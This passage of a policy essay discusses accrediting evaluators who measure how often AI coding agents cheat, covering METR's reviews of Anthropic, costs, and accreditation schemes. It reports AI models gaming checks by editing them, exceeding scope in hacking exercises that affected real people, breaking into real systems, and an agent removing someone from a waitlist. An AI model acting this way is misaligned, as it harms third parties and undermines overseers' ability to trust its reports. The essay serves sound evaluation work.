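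A frozen version is a dated copy of the model that the developer promises not to change. It keeps the agent the same throughout the test, provided the promise also covers the developer's hidden instructions, safety filters and server software. The evaluator could check for changes by repeating part of the test later, but this takes many rollouts when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the cheating rate from 6% to 9%, the evaluator would need about 1,200 independent rollouts before the change and another 1,200 after it.

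The frozen version may also differ from the product customers use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. If the runs were independent, the rate of going beyond scope in that exercise is probably between 11% and 35%, but only for the model without those safeguards.

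Logs let other people recheck what happened. The institute first reported the incident in August 2026. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

Incomplete logs can be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three cases in July. In August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic found a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

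In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. An evaluator who copied "no internet access" from the protocol into the test report would have misreported the test conditions.

The evaluator also needs continued access to the model to run the test again, perhaps with different wording. Developers could keep retired versions available to evaluators, but not the public, for a fixed period, say two years. Evaluators could then still repeat Sarkar's experiment.

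Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because an evaluator can store the weights and give copies to other laboratories without asking the developer. This makes them the obvious choice for developing a method. But many customers want to know about closed models, and the method may work less well on those.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is testing. Measuring how often a released agent cheats takes little more than an account, a frozen version of the agent and money for tokens. If the developer shows only a summary of the agent's reasoning, the evaluator can still see that the agent edited a check, but may find it harder to tell whether the agent suspected it was being tested. Measuring an unreleased model, or checking a company's claims about its own research, requires much more cooperation from the developer.

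### Impartiality

METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 funding update on its website. METR discloses that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. It took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

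Taking payment from a customer would not disqualify a laboratory from accreditation, since customers pay for most laboratory tests. But an evaluator that loses access to a company's internal models can no longer study them, whereas a water laboratory that loses a customer can still sample the same river.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

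ISO/IEC 17025 is less strict than the rules for financial auditors and would let an evaluator manage social ties, for instance by keeping people with close friends at a company away from tests of its agents. METR has harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which is some reason to doubt that social ties have compromised METR's judgement. The concern about revocable access is harder to answer, because nobody can know what METR would have written if its access could not be revoked.

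Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. However, the six METR researchers it admitted under this arrangement use its laptops, offices and internal tools, so they depend on it operationally, at least for that project.

The rules on publication are probably the more important safeguard. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

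Such terms are not yet standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. The plan would start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so someone outside the industry would need to choose which evaluators to fund.

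AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It could help evaluators refuse bad terms, particularly if most of them adopt it. But it covers the relationship between evaluator and developer, so an evaluator could meet it while using a judge model that misses half of all cheating. It is also voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

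### What METR could conclude and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic give the best public picture of what an outsider can learn from a developer's internal evidence, though they are not propensity tests. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and crude to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests.

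Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). This was an older engagement in which Anthropic could veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version had persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, but readers could not see those examples.

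METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

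One of the published analyses used a benchmark index and estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. As with cheating rates, the statistical interval was narrower than the range of estimates produced by different analytical choices.

Readers can examine that analysis, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without the redacted evidence.

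Access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of 2. The private report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

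A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic why the report was redacted. Replying for the company, White (2026) refused to provide the unredacted version because the missing information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Some redactions matter less. METR (2025) judged that those in an earlier Anthropic risk report were justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

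ISO/IEC 17025 would not have required Anthropic to publish anything. An accredited laboratory reports to its customer and normally has to keep the customer's information confidential. Assessors from the accreditation body can inspect the underlying records, so accreditation can give outsiders some confidence in work they aren't allowed to see. But the assessors judge the laboratory's competence from a sample of its work and don't confirm each result.

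Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from bad ones. Cotra works at METR but was giving personal views. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of auditing and verification because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The same objection applies to accrediting propensity tests, though a cheating rate is much narrower than the risk of losing control.

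Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code. That would not be enough detail for a cheating test, because a second evaluator would have to guess the judge's prompt.

A report on a cheating test contains less confidential information than a report on a company's research. The evaluator could publish the agent's version, the scaffold, the judge's prompt and error rates, the uncertainty budget, and the number of cheating, honest and unclassifiable rollouts in each scenario. These details shouldn't help a competitor much.

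The scenarios are harder to publish, because a future model may train on them. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but accepts withholding some material to prevent misuse and this kind of contamination. The evaluator could publish a quarter of the scenarios and lend the rest to a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and the evaluator's expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

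### What a trial would cost

Suppose eight laboratories test one agent, and each runs 20 scenarios 50 times, for 1,000 rollouts per laboratory and 8,000 in total. The prices in the table are assumptions, and the price of a rollout is the least certain because it depends on the model and the length of the task.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | 8,000 rollouts at $2 | $16,000 |
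| Running the judge model | 8,000 transcripts at $0.20 | $1,600 |
| Human scoring | 500 transcripts per laboratory, 20 minutes each, at $75 an hour | $100,000 |
| Laboratories' software and analysis | 6 weeks per laboratory at $4,000 a week | $192,000 |
| Organiser | Two people for 26 weeks at $4,000 a week each | $208,000 |
| Total | | About $518,000 |

The 500 transcripts are the 300 that every laboratory would score and 200 from that laboratory's own rollouts. Running the test twice, once with the organiser's software and once with each laboratory's own, would add less than $18,000. Even at $20 per rollout, the single run would cost about $660,000 in total. The larger design, with five test items and 48,000 rollouts, would cost about $600,000 at the lower price and $1.5 million at the higher.

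Most of the cost would be staff time. Each laboratory would need about ten person-weeks, a little over a third of what METR used for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Excluding the organiser's costs, each laboratory's share would be about $39,000. The whole trial would cost less than 1% of what METR raised in six months, so the field could afford it, although a small evaluator might struggle to spare the staff.

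Time is a bigger problem. The whole exercise might take 24 weeks: eight to recruit laboratories and agree on the protocol, three for practice runs, four for the real test, five for the scoring round and any changes to the definition of cheating, and four for the analysis. Little of that time would be spent running the rollouts. If each takes half an hour and a laboratory runs 50 at once, it can finish 1,000 in ten hours.

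New models appear faster than such a trial can finish. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. About ten weeks later, on 22 September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A trial that began in mid-July would finish at the end of December, by which time Gray Swan's tracker already listed Claude Fable 5.2.

The trial would still be worth running, even though its cheating rate for the agent tested would be out of date, because its main purpose is to measure how much laboratories differ when they use the method. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A report on a hosted agent could similarly state that its result lapses when the developer replaces the tested version.

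### Flexible scope

Accreditation bodies can already accommodate frequent changes by granting a flexible scope, which is allowed under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Under a fixed scope, a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water has to apply for an extension before it can offer accredited tests for cadmium. With a flexible scope covering metals in water by one type of instrument, the laboratory could add cadmium or update its procedure without waiting for approval. It must first show assessors that it can validate such changes properly, and it must keep an up-to-date list of the tests it offers.

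A flexible scope of accreditation for an AI evaluator might cover "cheating by coding agents on tasks with automatic checks". The evaluator could then write new scenarios, improve the scaffold or replace the judge model, validating each change itself. It couldn't use the same accreditation for a test of whether a chatbot lies to customers, which would need its own definition, scenarios and evidence.

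Even under a flexible scope, the evaluator would have to check whether its method still works on each new agent. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* describes an extreme case from June 2026, when METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

| Evidence | What to do for a new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares files | Check quickly | The agent may use tools that leave different traces |
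| Judge's error rates and detection limit | Measure again | A judge can be less accurate on another model's transcripts |
| Working range | Measure again if behaviour or transcript length has changed a lot | Scenarios may be too tempting or not tempting enough |
| Robustness to wording and scaffold | Repeat for the most important factors | The same change can raise one model's rate and lower another's |
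| Evaluation awareness | Measure again | The new model may recognise tests more often |
| Laboratory effect | Use the old estimate, with a warning | A new trial would take too long |

One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, so evaluators shouldn't assume that last year's check is still valid.

Most of this work would fit between releases. Reviewers would need 200 hours, or about a week and a half for four people, to measure the judge's errors using 500 honest transcripts and 100 containing cheating. That would cost $15,000 at the rate above. A robustness experiment with 8,000 rollouts would add about $18,000. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with what matters for the decision. That advice could justify skipping some of the robustness work.

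A test is harder to validate on an agent that rarely cheats, because the 100 transcripts with cheating may be difficult to find. An agent that cheats in 6% of rollouts would produce them in about 1,700 rollouts, but one that cheats in 0.8% would need 12,500, too many for reviewers to read. The evaluator would then have to use staged cheating or transcripts from an older model, which are weaker evidence of how well the judge performs on the new one.

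Flexible scope also requires the accreditation body to place a lot of trust in the laboratory, because assessors normally see its changes only afterwards. ISO/IEC 17011 allows up to two years between assessments, so an evaluator with a new model to test every ten weeks could revalidate its test ten times before anyone from the accreditation body looked at the evidence. The body would probably want to see the evaluator validate its test on several models under a fixed scope before letting it make changes without prior approval.

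## Accreditation schemes and rules that now apply to AI testers

No evaluator seems to have reached that stage with a propensity test, but several other kinds of recognition for AI testers appeared in 2026. A customer who sees "accredited" on a report about a cheating agent therefore needs to know whether the assessors examined the firm, its staff, its management system or the test itself.

### Singapore's programme for testing firms

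Businesses in Singapore that wanted an outside firm to test their AI products had no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), responded with the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the government announced in May 2026. On 14 October, IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026).

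Only one of the five criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* concerns testing. For that criterion, assessors check the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The other four criteria concern the company, which must, for example, commit to doing business in Singapore.

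The recognition is limited in scope, as accreditation is under ISO/IEC 17025. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said the recognition covers particular testing skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. The foundation adds that an accredited firm's assessment addresses a defined set of risks and does not cover later changes to the AI system.

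The criteria require clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings, but they don't mention measurement uncertainty or comparisons with other testers. The underlying guidelines may cover some of this, but a customer can't assume that an accredited firm knows how often its judge model is wrong.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms have to apply again and may face updated criteria. The foundation charges no fees, so it has no financial reason to keep applicants happy. But it wants to build the industry and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which gives it some interest in accrediting many firms.

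The foundation's earlier test projects show the kind of work these firms do. By May 2026, testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. AIDX tested a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and Knovel Engineering tested a voicebot that trains medical students to talk to patients. In projects like these, the customer mostly wants to know what to fix before release, so a list of faults may be more useful than a precise fault rate.

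Testing agents brings the programme closer to propensity testing. On the day it named the first firms, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. One of Ng's examples was an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test of how often an agent does such things would be a propensity test, so the foundation might one day accredit firms to run one, though the firms would still have to validate it.

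### CREST's standard for security testers

CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched its Security Testing of AI standard in August 2026. Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) or apply for both together. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the standard covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, memory, tools and data sources. Assessors also look at how testers support their conclusions.

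Penetration testers, like capability testers, can prove a finding with a single success. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send out a customer's password, the tester can show the transcript and doesn't need an error bar. A firm could therefore be very good at making agents misbehave but have no validated way to measure how often they misbehave unprompted.

CREST also has a July 2026 accreditation for firms that use AI as a tool in ordinary penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms that hold it. It covers using AI responsibly, not testing AI, but "accredited by CREST for AI" could describe either kind of accreditation.

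### Inspectors and certifiers

In June 2026 the American accreditation body ANAB accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The lab examines the safety of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. An inspection body decides whether a product meets certain requirements, sometimes by professional judgement, whereas a testing laboratory measures a property by a stated method. The lab could therefore conclude that a warehouse robot meets a safety requirement, but its accreditation wouldn't show that it can measure how often a coding agent cheats.

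According to ANAB (2026), the lab serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own Halos products. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial interest in its customers passing, even though ANAB considers the lab impartial.

UKAS has accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company, to certify AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI is also accredited to assess high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, including systems that infer emotions. In October 2026 it launched schemes for biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

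In the language-model scheme, BSI does the testing itself. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers to evaluate a customer's adapted model against defined, measurable criteria. BSI's accreditation for certifying management systems would not by itself cover these tests, although customers could easily assume it did.

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect things such as cars and lifts, will offer a joint AI certificate from 2027. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by "manage it", reports that they tested it with three partners, including the police of Baden-Württemberg. The certificate covers an AI system in a particular use, so a testing firm could not apply for one.

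The table compares these schemes with ISO/IEC 17025.

| Scheme | Who or what receives recognition | What the assessors examine | Do they check the validity of a named test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's programme | Testing firm | Track record, finances, capacity and claimed testing services | Partly, against general guidelines |
| CREST's AI standard | Security firm | Staff, methods, tools and quality controls | Methods, but probably not error rates |
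| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Competence, consistency and impartiality | Only where an inspection depends on a test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company that develops or uses AI | Management system | No |
| TÜV's certificate | AI system | Quality and safety in a particular use | No |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory | Staff, equipment, management and methods | Yes, for each test in the scope |

### Is any behaviour test in an ISO/IEC 17025 scope?

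IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* explains that a laboratory proposes its own scope when it applies for accreditation. The scope can be very specific. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), for a laboratory near Barcelona, is eight pages long. One entry is bulk current injection, a test of whether electronics keep working when a current disturbs their cables, and the scope gives the exact method, ISO 11452-4. An AI evaluator's scope might similarly list "rate of undisclosed cheating by coding agents, in-house method 3, version 2".

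No known English-language source describes an accreditation scope that includes an entry of this kind or any other test of a language model's behaviour. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because accreditation bodies keep separate registers, often in their own languages. A laboratory in China, South Korea or France could have such a scope without attracting attention abroad. The French accreditation of CLR Labs for attack tests on biometric systems shows that accreditation bodies will accept tests of AI products when standard methods exist.

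Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that might help. It would cover benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) for generative AI, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says it should make results more reproducible and comparable. The standard seems more likely to describe good practice than to specify a complete test for cheating, in which case laboratories would still have to validate their own tests. If it did specify a complete test, they would only need to verify it.

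An accredited evaluator would also have to tell its accreditation body about its judge model. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces guidance for accredited organisations that use AI in their own work. It adds no new requirements, but it reminds them to report significant plans to use AI, including the system's purpose, how much they will rely on it, and the training data or knowledge behind it. An evaluator whose judge comes from an AI company could easily report its purpose and how much they will rely on it, but probably couldn't say much about the training data.

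### Guidance for evaluators

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-government network that ran the joint testing exercises, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance explicitly excludes propensity evaluations, and it also excludes tests of agents, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. Our cheating test would therefore be out of scope for several reasons even if it measured a capability.

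Much of the advice would still help. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, repeat each item, keep full logs, report uncertainty and check judge models against human verdicts on a representative sample. If a model's output includes a statement that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects the result. An evaluator who did all this would have much of a validation file.

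Other advice would need changing. The network treats cheating as a fault that spoils a capability test and suggests removing the opportunity, for instance by disabling internet access. In a cheating test, removing every opportunity would produce a blank, a test with no cheating to detect. The network also recommends adjusting prompts to get the performance the evaluator wants to measure, which could change the behaviour that a propensity test is meant to count.

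Evaluators should borrow the rule of using separate data for such adjustments and for the final measurement, with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point. Suppose the evaluator from the uncertainty budget has 500 honest transcripts and 100 with cheating, and uses three quarters of each to improve its judge's prompt. It measures the judge's errors on the rest, so that it doesn't test the prompt on the transcripts used to improve it. With only 125 honest transcripts left for measurement, the standard uncertainty of the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.9 percentage points. But the uncertainty of the final result only grows from about ±4.9 to ±5.2 points, because the choice of scenarios still contributes most of it.

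The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft released in January 2026. It too covers automated benchmarks, for both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, and asks readers which of the draft's practices are established and which are still emerging. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. UK AISI says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents' capabilities, so evaluators may wait some time for official advice on propensities.

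NIST has also started testing AI models itself. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, uses data that the models' developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Participation is voluntary, and a published result is not government approval.

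This programme tests models rather than testers, but the two overlap when a tester uses a model as a judge. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. Once the programme expands to language tasks, someone could contribute several hundred coding transcripts that people have classified as cheating or honest. NIST could then measure how often each model misclassifies them. Evaluators would get error rates measured outside their own laboratories, on transcripts that no judge had trained on. They would still need to check the judge on transcripts from their own agents.

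### What the rules ask of developers

New rules and commitments in Europe and the United States apply mainly to AI developers, though they will probably create work for outside testers.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the agent's behaviour in the test rather than a fault in the test. For the cheating rate, the main threats to internal validity are mistakes by the judge and bugs in the scaffold. External validity means that the result also holds in real use, which is doubtful if the agent recognises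 that it is being tested.

AI researchers often use "reproducibility" to mean that someone else gets the same result from the same code and data, whereas metrologists use it to mean how closely results from different laboratories agree. An evaluator could meet the first requirement by publishing its software, but to meet the second it would need other evaluators to run the test.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum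 standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before they have standards to audit against.

An audit differs from an accredited test. Auditors compare what a company has done with criteria such as a law or the company's own safety policy, and report whether it complied. A laboratory measures something by a validated method and reports a value with its uncertainty.

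Suppose a developer's policy commits it to testing each model for cheating before release. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test each time, recorded the results and sent them to the right managers, even if the judge model used in the test missed half of the cheating. An accredited laboratory should have discovered how much the judge model missed, but it wouldn't normally find out whether the managers read its report. A regulator who cares about both the procedure and the test's accuracy would need an audit and a test. The auditor could commission the test from a laboratory, much as a financial auditor may ask a specialist to value a company's property.

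### Should accreditation wait?

The UK government considered this question before most of these schemes existed. UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems:

- certifying or registering individual professionals
- certifying the processes that firms use, such as a bias audit
- accrediting the firms

It chose the first for the near term and judged the market too immature for the other two to achieve their full benefits.

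Some of its reasons are practical. AI assurance firms do such varied work that general requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and there are few technical standards to assess them against. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, respondents reported an average wait of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

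The government also objects, more fundamentally, that best practice is still emerging, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification could also make firms slower to adopt better methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR has similar doubts about calling evaluations audits before the field has settled on its methods.

Supporters of accreditation mostly cite credibility. Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, argues that safety evaluations are credible only if evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality against recognised standards. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said at a Singapore summit in May that accreditation lets testers prove their competence, independence and consistency. April Chin of Resaro, which later became one of the first five accredited firms, hoped it would also give the field a common vocabulary. All three organisations stand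 to gain from accreditation.

The best argument for accrediting evaluators early may come from the text of ISO/IEC 17025, though none of these statements includes it. An evaluator that wanted its accreditation to cover a cheating test would have to document every significant source of uncertainty. Evaluators can do this without accreditation, but few have a strong reason to, because reporting a wide uncertainty interval makes their work look worse than that of a competitor who reports none.

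The forensic precedent is the best evidence against this argument. Accredited crime laboratories also had to validate their methods, but assessors accepted too little evidence. The same could easily happen with AI. According to the UK government, testing firms in Britain already struggle to find people with the right skills. Accreditation bodies would have to recruit their technical assessors from the same small group.

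An official label could also do more harm when the public trusts it. In a survey cited in "manage it", 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably, while only 6% trusted the manufacturers. People would probably believe a cheating rate that was far too low more readily if it came from an accredited evaluator than from a developer.

The UK's objections are strongest against broad schemes that accredit a firm for AI testing in general. The variety of firms' work matters much less if the scope of accreditation is a single test, and a flexible scope would address much of the concern about fixing methods too early. Accreditation could still imply a consensus, because few readers will know that a laboratory can validate a method by itself. The evaluator could reduce this risk by stating in each report that no other laboratory has reproduced the result.

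Professional certification avoids some of these problems, but not the main one. It could show that an evaluator's staff understand statistics and know how to validate a judge model, but not that they had validated the one they used.

Singapore's foundation faced much the same problem as the British government, that customers could not tell which firms were competent, and decided to accredit firms anyway. Annual renewal gives it a chance to correct early mistakes. To avoid the forensic laboratories' mistake, it could ask each of the five firms for the measured error rates of its judge models at the first renewals, due in October 2027.
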